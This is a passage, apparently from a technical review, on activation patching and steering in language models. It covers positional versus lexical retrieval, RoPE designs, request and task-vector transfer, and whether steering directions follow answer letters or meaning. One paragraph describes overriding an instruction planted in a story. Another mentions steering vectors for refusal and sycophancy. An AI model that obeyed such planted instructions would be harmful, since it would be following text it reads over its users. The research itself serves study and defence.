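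| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bell curve for position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare their average of 0.95 with the 0.44 of the exact-position formula, which represents the earlier view that models retrieve by position alone. That formula scores below an even spread because the measure heavily penalises giving no probability to replies the model often makes, so its low score doesn't show that position is useless as a predictor. The bell curve by itself is a fairer comparison, and it averages about 0.76. More than half of the improvement over the earlier view therefore comes from blurring the position, and the rest from adding the name and the pointer.

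The abstract's "95% agreement" describes how closely the formula matches averaged probabilities, not how many replies it predicts. For each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the researchers averaged the probabilities over 150 patched runs, then fitted and tested the formula on these averages. An average can look mixed either because every run combines three signals or because different runs follow different signals.

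Another of their experiments suggests that the signals combine within a run. When the researchers made position agree with the pointer or with the name, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the item on which the two agreed. If some runs had followed only an imprecise position signal, they should still have produced items from neighbouring groups.

### How position encoding changes the mixture

Attention needs some way to register word order. Most of the models above use *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that grows with its position in the text. How well a query matches a key then depends partly on how far apart the two tokens are. All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied apply RoPE in every layer, but many newer models vary it between layers. Some of their layers are local, where a token can attend only to a window of recent tokens,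 and others are global. A common design keeps RoPE in the local layers and weakens or removes it in the global ones.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching experiment on 22 models, 13 with uniform RoPE and nine hybrids. Each model did 29 combinations of task and question with 20 groups, 1,000 times each. The paper summarises the results as the ratio of positional replies (P) to lexical (L) and reflexive (R) replies combined, $r_{\text{pos}} = P/(L+R)$. The table gives seven of the models, with shares in per cent.

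| Model | Position encoding | $r_{\text{pos}}$ | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three | Same as unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | uniform | 1.85 | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | uniform | 0.65 | 26.2 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | uniform | 0.59 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Command R7B | hybrid | 0.53 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
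| SmolLM3 3B | hybrid | 0.49 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | hybrid | 0.34 | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4 2B | hybrid | 0.28 | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

Every model with uniform RoPE had a ratio of at least 0.59, and every hybrid had a ratio of at most 0.53. Enouen and Galhotra conclude that models with uniform RoPE rely primarily on position. Position has the largest of the three shares in these models, but it is larger than the other two combined in only four of the 13.

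The separation also fails on some individual tasks, and the ratio leaves out replies that match none of the three mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such replies cluster around the donor's position, so many of them may come from a blurred positional signal. If we count all of them as positional, which is surely too many, SmolLM3 has a ratio of 1.56 and Llama-3.1 8B one of 1.27, and the ratios of the two kinds of model overlap. The two kinds may therefore differ partly in how often position leads to exactly the right group.

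Copying the end-of-turn token between two task prompts gave evidence that Gemma-3-27B stores a slot or label. Its positional share here, measured on lists of 20 groups, is 21%, less than half its reflexive share. The two results are compatible, but they make it risky to assume that the model would rely on slots in a long list of tasks.

The 22 models differ in more than position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models, each with 665 million parameters, that other researchers had trained the same way except for their attention design. On the boxes task, the model with RoPE and global attention in every layer had a ratio of 0.30. Making half of the layers local while keeping RoPE in all of them raised the ratio to 0.40. Also removing RoPE from the global layers lowered it to 0.14. After further training on longer texts, the three ratios were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13, respectively.

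This is good evidence that removing RoPE from global layers can weaken positional retrieval, although each design was trained only once. Removing RoPE doesn't fully explain the larger comparison, because seven of the nine hybrids are Gemma models, which don't remove it entirely from their global layers. Gemma-3 applies RoPE in every layer and makes most of the rotations slower in the global ones. In this respect it is closer to the second small model, whose ratio did not fall.

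Enouen and Galhotra trace the change to *ordering IDs*, an idea from earlier work by Prakash and colleagues. As the model reads the list, it marks each answer with its place, such as "third", and later uses these marks to find the answer at the place it needs. Linear probes recovered an item's place with 94.8% accuracy from the first small model and 82.7% from the one without global RoPE. They recovered the object that went with each box about 99% of the time in both. The model without global RoPE seems to record places less clearly, though 82.7% is far above the 5% expected from guessing. Probe accuracy also doesn't measure how much the model relies on this record.

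The small model without global RoPE was much better than the full-RoPE model at finding every value that belonged to a key in a long text (80.8% against 35.0%), but worse at picking one of four similar keys. When the keys shared two of their four words, it scored 57.4% and the full-RoPE model scored 84.6%. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this to the shift from position towards names and pointers. But the model with local layers and RoPE everywhere also lost accuracy on similar keys (75.4%) without a matching shift, so the shift is probably not the whole explanation.

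### Tracking the panel or the letter in a list of images

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, studied position in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor and recipient images had the same shapes in different orders and entirely different letters. If the donor's answer was in the third panel, copying that position to the recipient should make the model name the letter in the recipient's third panel.

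The researchers patched the last token of the prompt at each of the model's 36 layers. Up to layer 20, the reply hardly ever changed. From layer 23 to 29, the model tended to name the letter that the recipient had in the donor's panel, and at layer 24 it did so in 78.6% of cases. From layer 30, it gave the donor's own letter. As in the text experiments, the activation first holds a pointer and later the answer. Copying the requested shape accounted for at most 6.2% of replies at any layer, because the model had already matched the shape with a panel at an earlier token.

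A harder task was to list the letters in all panels with a given shape. To keep track of its progress, the model could store the number of letters written, the set of panels it has dealt with, or the place it has reached. To test which it stores, Gandikota and colleagues copied the activation at the last comma of a donor run into the last token of a recipient run's prompt. In the donor run, the model had already written the letters from panels 2 and 4. In the recipient run, it had written nothing, and the hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, with the letters Y, T, E and W.

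| What the copied activation holds | What the model does with it | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| "two letters written" | skips two hearts | E |
| "panels 2 and 4 done" | takes the first heart in neither panel | Y |
| "done up to panel 4" | takes the first heart after panel 4 | W |

At layers 13 to 18, the model answered E in 78% to 91% of cases, so the comma holds a count at first. At layer 20 it answered W in 98.4% of cases, and it almost never answered Y. Gandikota and colleagues call the stored place a *cursor*. All panels are the same width, so this test can't distinguish "the fourth panel" from a location in the image.

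Besides the cursor, the model evidently uses the letters already in its reply to avoid panels it has dealt with. When the researchers put the second matching letter before the first in the reply, the model usually went on to the third, which a cursor at the first panel would not predict. When they stopped the last comma from attending to the second matching letter, the model wrote that letter again in about half of the lists.

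The written letter also helps set the cursor. The researchers took a strip in which the last written letter, T, was in panel 3 and made a copy with T in panel 4. For 16 attention heads at the written T, they then replaced the original image's keys with the copy's. In 84.2% of cases, the model skipped panel 4 and went to the next matching panel, as if it had just read T there. Making the same change for 16 random heads from the same layers never had this effect.

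These results don't show whether the model crosses off panels or letters. If it crossed off letters, it would skip a second copy of a letter it had just written. To test this, Gandikota and colleagues put the same letter in the next matching panel. The model wrote it again in 95.8% of lists, almost as often as it wrote a new letter in that place (96.6%). A general habit of repetition can't explain this, since the model repeated a written letter in only 0.1% of its answers on longer strips without duplicates. So the model was following panels, and because two of them now held the same letter, it must have used something besides the letter to tell which one it had just read.

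## Moving an instruction from one prompt to the content of another

In the list experiments, the researchers traced how the model found the item specified by a question. The model also has to store the question itself. If it stores "find the city" separately from the text it has to search, copying that stored state into another prompt should make it search the new text for a city. In a labelled choice, the state would be a criterion, such as "the playful one", which later layers could apply to whatever options are in the new prompt.

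### A question from one prompt and a story from another

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this with prompts that contain a short story and a question about it. They call the effect *request-patching*. Take these two prompts:

- Donor: a story about Christopher, a veterinarian in Valencia. "What is the city of the story?"
- Recipient: a story about Bob, who is in Paris. "What is the name of the main character?"

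Without a patch, the model replies "Valencia" to the donor and "Bob" to the recipient. The researchers copied the residual-stream vector of the donor's last token into the recipient's last token, one layer at a time. They looked for three replies, and the table shows where each appeared in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model.

| What the copied activation holds | What later layers do with it | Reply | Layers |
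|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the reply depends on yet | answer the recipient's own question | Bob | up to about 13 |
| The donor's request, "the city" | find the city in the recipient's story | Paris | 15 and 16 |
| The donor's finished answer | write it | Valencia | from about 27 |

The reply "Paris" answers the donor's question using the recipient's story. "Paris" does not appear in the donor, so later layers must have read it in the recipient. The request for a city must have come from the pasted vector, because the recipient contains no such request. The last token can still attend to the recipient's own question, but the pasted request overrides it.

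The patch has no such effect at layer 14, but at layer 15 the model answers the donor's question about the recipient's story as accurately as it answers ordinary questions. Variengien and Winsor doubt that the model processes a question in a single layer. They suggest that it mostly processes the question at the question's own tokens and that attention then carries the result to the last token.

A late patch transmits "Valencia" because the model has already searched the donor's story. By layer 27, attention has brought the city's name into the last token's vector, and the remaining layers mainly turn that vector into the next word. The vector may still contain the request, but the search that used it is finished. A patch between layers 16 and 27 presumably has a mixed effect, because some attention heads have already searched the donor's story while others, in higher layers, have yet to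 search the recipient's.

### How general the effect is

Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment on 18 models, from GPT-2 small with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. Their 15 sets of prompts cover six kinds of task, including translation, code and tracking quantities. Within a set, every question can be asked about every text, and different questions about the same text always have different answers, so the first word of the reply shows which question the model answered. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time.

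The first version of the paper (2023) describes the patch as enforcing a division of labour between layers. The layers that form the request have no access to the recipient's text, and the layers that search this text can get the donor's request only from the pasted vector. In 98 of the 106 combinations, the answer to the donor's question about the recipient's text still received at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. The researchers chose the best layer for each combination from these same results, so this figure is probably a little too high. The effect was missing in large models on a task that only requires repeating an earlier pattern of characters. Variengien and Winsor tentatively attribute this to the models' width and the task's simplicity.

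A pasted vector might produce the right answer in a way the model never uses on ordinary prompts. To check this in Pythia-2.8B, the researchers wrote prompts that combined the donor's question with the recipient's story. The late layers' attention patterns and contributions to the answer differed by less than 12% between these prompts and the patched runs.

The patch can also override an instruction hidden in the recipient's text. The researchers took stories whose city the model had to name and inserted a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that named another city. Pythia-12B answered only 15.5% of these prompts correctly. Patching from a single clean prompt with the same question raised its accuracy to 97.5%.

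### Whether the request is a criterion or a place

The criterion "the city" depends on content, but the experiment doesn't fully rule out that the model stored a position instead. The story about Valencia gives the city first, then the occupation and then the name. If most stories follow this order, "the first detail in the story" would also lead to Paris. A recipient prompt that introduces Bob before Paris would distinguish between the two explanations.

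Some evidence suggests that Pythia-2.8B follows content. Certain attention heads help retrieve the city only when it is a particular one, such as Cusco, so they must respond to the word itself and not just its position. However, different heads retrieve the city on different prompts, so some of the others may rely on position.

The location of the question matters less. In one set of prompts, some put the question before the story and others put it after, and patches between the two formats still work. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the vector represents the meaning of the question and not surface features of the text. But their sample prompts word the question the same way in both formats, so the test mainly shows that the representation of the request doesn't depend on where the question appears. Paraphrased questions would be a better test of meaning.

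The last words of the prompt could also reveal the request. In the basic format, the prompt ends with a phrase such as "The story takes place in", which already shows that the answer should be a city. The Pythia-2.8B results in the table avoid this problem because all those prompts end with the same words, "The answer is", and an opening quotation mark.

### Tasks that the model infers from examples

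A prompt can also specify a task through examples alone. Given "cat → CAT, dog → DOG, bird →", a model replies "BIRD" without being told to use capitals. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tried to move such inferred tasks between prompts in the 28-layer model Llama-3.2-3B. They used eight tasks, such as capitalising a word, repeating it or counting its letters, and gave five examples in each prompt.

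They first averaged the activations at the last token of the final example over ten donor prompts and copied the average into another prompt. The model never switched to the donor's task, whichever of the 28 layers they patched, even though a probe identified the task from the same token with 100% accuracy from layer 4 upwards. Patching the first token of the new input also never switched the task at any layer, and a probe on that token was at most 83% accurate.

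The perfect probe accuracy is not very surprising, because the last token of an example belongs to its answer, and "CAT", "5" and "positive" already look like answers to different tasks. A simple explanation for the failed patch is that the other four examples still demonstrate the recipient's task. Setting the patched token to zero at layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%, so the model can do without that token, and the failed patch reveals little about what the token carries.

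Cheng and Zhang then patched many tokens at once. In the case they studied most closely, the examples in the donor prompt showed each word being capitalised, and those in the recipient prompt showed it being repeated. The table gives the share of 50 patched runs at layer 8 in which the model capitalised the new word.

| Tokens replaced in the recipient | Donor's task carried out |
|---|---|
| Inputs of all five examples | 0% |
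| Answers of all five examples | 94% |
| Inputs and answers of all five examples | 96% |

Replacing both the input and the answer of only the final example had no effect. Across three pairs of tasks, replacing a random ten of the about 19 answer tokens in a prompt moved the task in only 10% of runs, while replacing all of them did so in 90%. Patching every token of the examples moved the task in 96% of runs at layer 8, but in only 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. By then, information from the original examples had probably already reached the tokens of the new input.

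Most pairs of tasks didn't transfer even with many positions. Transfer averaged 16.7% over all 56 pairs, and only seven reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang take this as evidence that the model stores a template for the form of the answer and that transfer requires compatible templates.

But some of these pairs could not have shown transfer. One task is to double a number, and no other task has numbers as inputs, so the model can't double anything in the other prompts. All seven pairs with doubling as the donor's task scored 0%. In the opposite direction, capitalising scored 100% on the doubling prompts, but capitalising a number leaves it unchanged, so a model that only copied its input would also have succeeded. Variengien and Winsor avoided this problem by requiring every question in a set to fit every text.

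### Why other researchers could move an inferred task with one vector

The 0% result seems to contradict earlier work. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, also patched a single token, the arrow at the end of the prompt, and did transfer inferred tasks. They took the vector from a donor prompt with a different input to keep the answer out of it, and the recipient prompt contained only the new input and an arrow. Across 18 tasks and several models, the patch preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. Without the patch or the examples, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

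The transfer still occurred when the recipient prompt contained examples of another task. In one test, the recipient's examples gave the last item of a list as the answer, and the pasted vector came from examples that gave the first. The model gave the first item in 78% of cases. An instruction to pick an item by position, inferred from examples, can therefore move to a new list, much as a stated request for a city can move to a new story.

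Cheng and Zhang's three single-token sites were the last token of the final example, the separator after it and the first token of the new input. None of these is the last token of the prompt, where Hendel and colleagues found the task. The 0% result therefore leaves open whether another single position can transfer an inferred task, although the title of Cheng and Zhang's paper suggests that none can.

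Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared several tokens in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A probe could identify the task from nearly every formatting token after the first example. But patching these tokens into a prompt without examples rarely restored the task, except for the colon just before the answer. So the model seems to assemble a usable version of the task only when it is about to answer.

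One vector isn't always enough, even at the last token. For two tasks that involved counting colours or fruits in a list, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy Li and colleagues measured with the examples present. When each answer had to combine several different tasks, the vector transmitted only the first task.

Rules that no single example can establish are also difficult to move. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*, compared two kinds of task in LLaMA-7B. In one, an example such as "China → Beijing" is almost enough to show that the task is to name capitals, and a vector from the last token worked well. In the other, the model had to answer 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones, so it needed several examples to locate the boundary.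 On the version with only the letters a and b, the model scored 78% with normal examples, 57% with a patched last token, and 66% when the researchers patched the answer token of every example into a prompt with random answers. Guessing would give 50%. The answer tokens therefore carry part of the rule that the last token lacks, but patching them doesn't fully restore it.

### When the model settles on a set of possible replies

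An instruction also determines which replies are possible. A question about the sentiment of a film review allows "positive" and "negative", and a four-option exam question allows A, B, C and D. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used this difference to find out when a model determines its set of possible replies. They copied the last token's activation from a sentiment question into an MMLU exam question. Each prompt began with four solved examples from the same task.

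Pythia-6.9B still answered the exam question with one of the four letters after a patch in its early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in its later layers. The change came at about the point where the model's intermediate predictions first narrowed to the allowed answers, usually in the first half of the layers. The change and the narrowing also came at about the same point in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Patches had a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, but its intermediate predictions didn't show at which layer the change would come, partly because they included "neutral", which wasn't one of the options.

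The researchers recorded which menu each reply came from, but not whether it matched the donor's answer. A late patch might therefore transfer a specific answer, such as "positive", or only the menu of "positive" and "negative". The intermediate predictions suggest that the menu comes first, since the ranking among the four letters kept changing after all four had reached the top. To test this by patching, the researchers could compare each reply with the donor's answer. If the replies came from the sentiment menu but didn't match the donor's answers, the patch would have transferred the menu without the donor's choice from it.

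The layer at which a model fixes its set of possible answers seems to depend on how much the sets in the two prompts differ. In Olmo 7B, Wiegreffe and colleagues' patches switched answers between numbers and letters only at about layer 29 of 32, far later than the change that Gupta and colleagues found. This may be because numbers and letters both name an option, so the model can wait until near the end to choose the symbol. A sentiment word is a different kind of answer, and the model may decide what kind of answer to give long before it chooses a symbol. At layers where a sentiment patch would already have replaced the whole set of answers, a patch between a prompt with "Task A" and one with "Task 1" could therefore still leave the symbol determined by the prompt receiving the patch.

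### What differs between stated and inferred tasks

A stated question occupies a few neighbouring tokens, and attention can bring its meaning to the last token in one step. When the model has to infer the task from examples, it must combine evidence spread over the prompt, which explains why patching one example has so little effect. By the middle layers, however, the last token can hold either kind of task. Comparing the 98 of 106 successes for stated requests with the 0% for inferred tasks exaggerates the difference, because the researchers patched different tokens.

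*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison by specifying the same tasks with examples and with instructions. A model might see several countries with their capitals, or the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". For each version, the researchers found the 20 attention heads whose outputs at the last token contributed most to correct answers, and added these outputs into one vector. Adding the instruction vector to prompts that didn't state the task raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

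The two versions relied mostly on different heads, sharing 7 of 20 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 of 20 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. These models have hundreds of heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The mechanisms therefore overlap, but a patch that captures a task inferred from examples may miss the same task when the prompt states it.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, as expected if each carried something the other lacked. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come just from intervening more strongly.

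## Whether a steering direction follows the answer's letter or its meaning

Davidson and colleagues specified a task by adding a vector to the model's activations. Researchers often build such a vector, called a *steering direction*, from multiple-choice questions and then measure its effect on more questions of the same kind. If "C" stood for "expected" in both sets, a shift towards C could mean that the direction promotes the judgement "expected" (content), the letter C (label) or the bottom option (position).

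### Building a direction from pairs of prompts

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took questions with two answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the other letter, and averaged the difference between the activations at the two letters across questions. The question is the same in both runs, so most of what is specific to it cancels out.

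The two runs also differ in their answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues note that the activations always separate by letter, and that they also separate by behaviour from about a third of the way through the layers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter went with the target behaviour to keep the letter out of the direction. If the behaviour contributes $b$ to the difference and the letter contributes $a$, half the pairs give $b + a$ and half give $b - a$, so the average is $b$. But even with the letters balanced, the directions worked better when the target answer had one letter than when it had the other, and which letter worked better varied between sets of questions.

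Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, instead kept the letters fixed while building the direction and changed them in the test. Their main data come from NormBank, a collection of situations that people have judged taboo, normal or expected. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. Each prompt describes a situation, lists "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ends with "Answer:". For the direction from taboo to expected, the researchers subtract the activation for the engineer from the activation for the chef and average over up to 2,048 such pairs:

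$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right).$$

Here $x_i^+$ is the prompt with the target judgement, $x_i^-$ is the prompt with the source judgement, and $h$ is the residual-stream vector at the last token, about three quarters of the way through the layers. In the test, they added $0.8v$ to $h$ at the same place. They did this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

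The two prompts in a pair list the same options with the same letters. But at the last token, a model that judges correctly is about to write C for the chef and A for the engineer, so $v$ can contain both a difference in meaning ("expected, not taboo") and a difference in letter ("C, not A"). If each letter labels the same option in the test, either part raises C relative to A, and the size of the gain doesn't show which part produced it.

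### Measuring the pull of the letter and of the judgement

Gao and colleagues keep the direction the same and give the letters new meanings, which they call *cross-encoding evaluation*. They then ask two questions about the same steered run. The *extraction-index effect* measures how far steering raises the letter that stood for the target when they built the direction over the letter that stood for the source. The *semantic-label effect* measures how far steering raises the letter that stands for the target now over the letter that stands for the source now. ("Semantic label" is their term for the judgement.)

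Let $\Delta s(o)$ be the change that steering makes to the logarithm of the probability of answer $o$. Let $o_{\text{old}}^{+}$ and $o_{\text{old}}^{-}$ be the original letters of the target and the source, and $o_{\text{new}}^{+}$ and $o_{\text{new}}^{-}$ their letters in the test. Then

$$E_{\text{idx}} = \Delta s(o_{\text{old}}^{+}) - \Delta s(o_{\text{old}}^{-}), \qquad E_{\text{sem}} = \Delta s(o_{\text{new}}^{+}) - \Delta s(o_{\text{new}}^{-}),$$

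and the *extraction-index advantage* is $E_{\text{idx}} - E_{\text{sem}}$.

Suppose A now means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. For the direction from taboo to expected, the index effect is still $\Delta s(C) - \Delta s(A)$, and the semantic effect is $\Delta s(A) - \Delta s(B)$. Averaged over the four models and three directions (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected), the index effect was 3.00 and the semantic effect was −0.33. Steering therefore multiplied the odds of the old target letter against the old source letter by about $e^{3.00} \approx 20$, but slightly lowered the odds of the letter that now had the target meaning against the letter that now had the source meaning.

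| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Index effect | Semantic effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 0 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | 4.04 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 3.17 |

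These figures are calculated after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. Across the five reassignments, the index effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and exceeded the semantic effect by 1.95 to 4.04.

The semantic effect can be negative even if the direction doesn't work against the judgement. In the worked example, a vector that only pushed the model from A to C would also lower A relative to B, and so produce a negative semantic effect. Averaging over all six rows, which the paper doesn't do, removes this overlap. Each judgement then has each letter equally often, so a pull towards a letter cancels out of the semantic effect and a pull towards a judgement cancels out of the index effect. The average index effect is 3.60 and the average semantic effect is 1.02. If the two pulls add up, the gain with the original letters should be about 4.6, which is what Gao and colleagues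 measured. The direction seems to carry some meaning, but nearly four fifths of the gain comes from the letters or their positions.

A second method, which steers selected attention heads instead of the residual stream, produced the same ordering. In the three models where this method raised the target's score in preliminary tests, the index effect ranged from 6.26 to 7.34 and the semantic effect from −3.05 to 1.71.

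### Separating the label from the row

In all these tests A was the top option and C the bottom one, so the index effect could have been an effect of position. Gao and colleagues therefore crossed the six assignments of meanings with three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six orders of the rows, which gives 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 versions of each question. One version lists "Z: normal", then "X: expected", then "Y: taboo". For the direction from taboo to expected, the three readings now make different predictions:

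| What the direction follows | Option it raises | Option it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Content | X, now "expected" | Y, now "taboo" |
| Label index | Z, third in its series | X, first in its series |
| Position | Y, in the bottom row | Z, in the top row |

The researchers first checked that each model understood the labels by asking questions such as "Which identifier means taboo?" They kept the 62 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and label set that passed. The table gives the average effects.

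| Model | Content | Label index | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The label index had a larger effect than position in every model, and a larger effect than content in every model except Qwen. Position had little effect in models other than Qwen, so the labels probably caused most of the effect in the earlier tests.

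"Label index" overstates how general the effect is, because its size depended heavily on which labels the test used. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3, and in Gemma it fell from 3.36 to 0.28 and 0.42 with the same sets. The effect would be equally strong with all three sets if the direction acted only on rank, and would disappear from lists without a C if it acted only on that letter. In these two models, most of the effect is specific to the letters A, B and C, and a small part transfers to other labels of the same rank. Qwen kept more of the effect with X/Y/Z (1.55 of 2.66). Lieberum and colleagues found a similar mixture in Chinchilla's correct letter heads.

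### At what depth the letters take over

The balance between letter and judgement also depends on the layer. Gao and colleagues built and added directions at four layers, all scaled to the same length, and measured the effects as differences in the probability of choosing each option. The semantic effects below are derived from the index effects and advantages they report.

| Depth | Gain with the original letters | Index effect | Semantic effect |
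|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | −0.048 |

Halfway through the model, the direction follows the judgement about twice as strongly as the letter, but 75% of the way through it follows only the letter. This change isn't visible in the gains measured with the original letters. A researcher who chose the layer with the largest gain would pick the one at 75% and get a direction that mainly controls letters. The shift from judgement to letter fits the evidence from multiple-choice questions that models first choose an option and then retrieve its letter in later layers.

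It also matters where in the prompt the activations come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the choice of prompt and token as a separate variable from the method that turns activations into a vector. Gao and colleagues compared directions from two tokens: the last token of the prompt and the last token of the situation, before the question and the options appear. The index effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 with the earlier token. This makes sense because activations at that point can't reflect that C will mean expected.

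But the earlier direction didn't follow the judgement either. Its semantic effect was 0.007, and it hardly changed the answers, even when the researchers scaled it up or added it at the token it came from. Gao and colleagues accept that the earlier activations may hold information that this intervention doesn't reveal. They made the comparison at about 75% depth, which may have been too late, since steering on the words of the tasks in Gemma-3-27B had collapsed beyond about 56% depth.

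### The small component that carries the effect

To find out which part of the direction moves the letters, Gao and colleagues calculated gradients of the letter scores. For letters A and B, the gradient

$$g = \nabla_h\left[z(A) - z(B)\right]$$

is the direction in which a small change to the activation $h$ raises A's score $z(A)$ over B's fastest. The researchers collected such gradients from many prompts and found a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, that contained most of them. The part of the steering direction inside this subspace had only 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the index effect. The rest of the direction had 84.6% of the squared length and kept 1.0% of the effect.

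This result is less surprising given how steering changes the scores. To a first approximation, adding $\alpha v$ changes the score difference by $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, so any part of $v$ at right angles to $g$ has no effect, whatever it represents. The subspace contained about 93% of the gradients' squared length, so almost any effect on the letter scores would have to come from the part of $v$ inside it, even an effect that followed the judgement.

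The component had an index effect of 0.207, while random vectors of the same length in the same subspace had an effect of only 0.009, so the effect depends on the component's particular direction within the subspace. A vector built from gradients alone to raise the old target letter over the old source letter had about twice the index effect of the original direction (0.417 against 0.215). An intervention designed only to favour certain letters therefore reproduces the pattern. Removing the component left a remainder with a semantic effect of just 0.006, so the component wasn't masking a pull towards the judgement.

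### Directions that follow the judgement instead

Gao and colleagues also averaged directions built under each of the six assignments, which largely cancelled the effect of the letters. In the 108-version test, this lowered the index advantage in all four models, on average from 0.58 to −0.96. Llama and Gemma now followed the judgement more than the label, as Qwen already had, while Mistral still followed the label slightly more. The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Someone who wanted to control the judgement but tested only with the original letters would therefore have ranked the two directions in the wrong order.

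On other tasks, even a direction from a single assignment sometimes follows meaning. In MNLI, the model judges whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the four models, the index effect was larger under all five reassignments, by 0.53 to 2.55. But Qwen's direction followed meaning every time, with an average index advantage of −1.97. Qwen was also better than Mistral at the task without steering, getting 61% to 83% right depending on the assignment, compared with Mistral's 36% to 45%. A model that understands the judgement better might yield a direction that captures more of it, but competence can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma got 64% to 67% right and had the largest index advantage, 3.09.

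Steering directions for Social Chemistry 101, which labels everyday actions bad, ok or good, favoured the judgement on average under all five reassignments. This may be due to steering depth rather than to directions for moral judgements of actions carrying more meaning. Gao and colleagues steered at about half depth in three of the four models on this task, and the NormBank directions also favoured the judgement at that depth. The steering strength and the way of pairing examples also differed. Repeating the test at 75% depth would show whether the subject matter makes any difference.

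### From a multiple-choice gain to what the model writes

Steering can raise accuracy by making a model prefer one answer, even when the answers are words. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Without steering, the model never answered "contradiction". Steering at layer 13 of 16 raised its accuracy on the contradictions to 100%. On questions where the right answer was always "entailment", the same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. On three other sets of reasoning questions, the vector gave the same accuracy as adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction". The vector still worked when added only at the final answer, but had no effect when added only while the model reasoned.

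The collapse may depend on the steering strength, which was 1.5. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored the "contradiction" answers without this damage, yet their table lists 100% accuracy on the full set of questions at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. Adding a constant bonus to the score for "contradiction" could also produce that accuracy, if the label already scored higher on the questions where it was right than on the others, but never high enough to be chosen.

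Gao and colleagues tested more directly whether multiple-choice gains carry over to free text. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three other language models scored 918 written answers from 0 to 10 for the target behaviour, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings of 180 of the answers. The multiple-choice and free-text tests use different scales and steering strengths, so only the presence and sign of an effect are comparable.

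| Behaviour | Change in the multiple-choice score | Change in the written answers |
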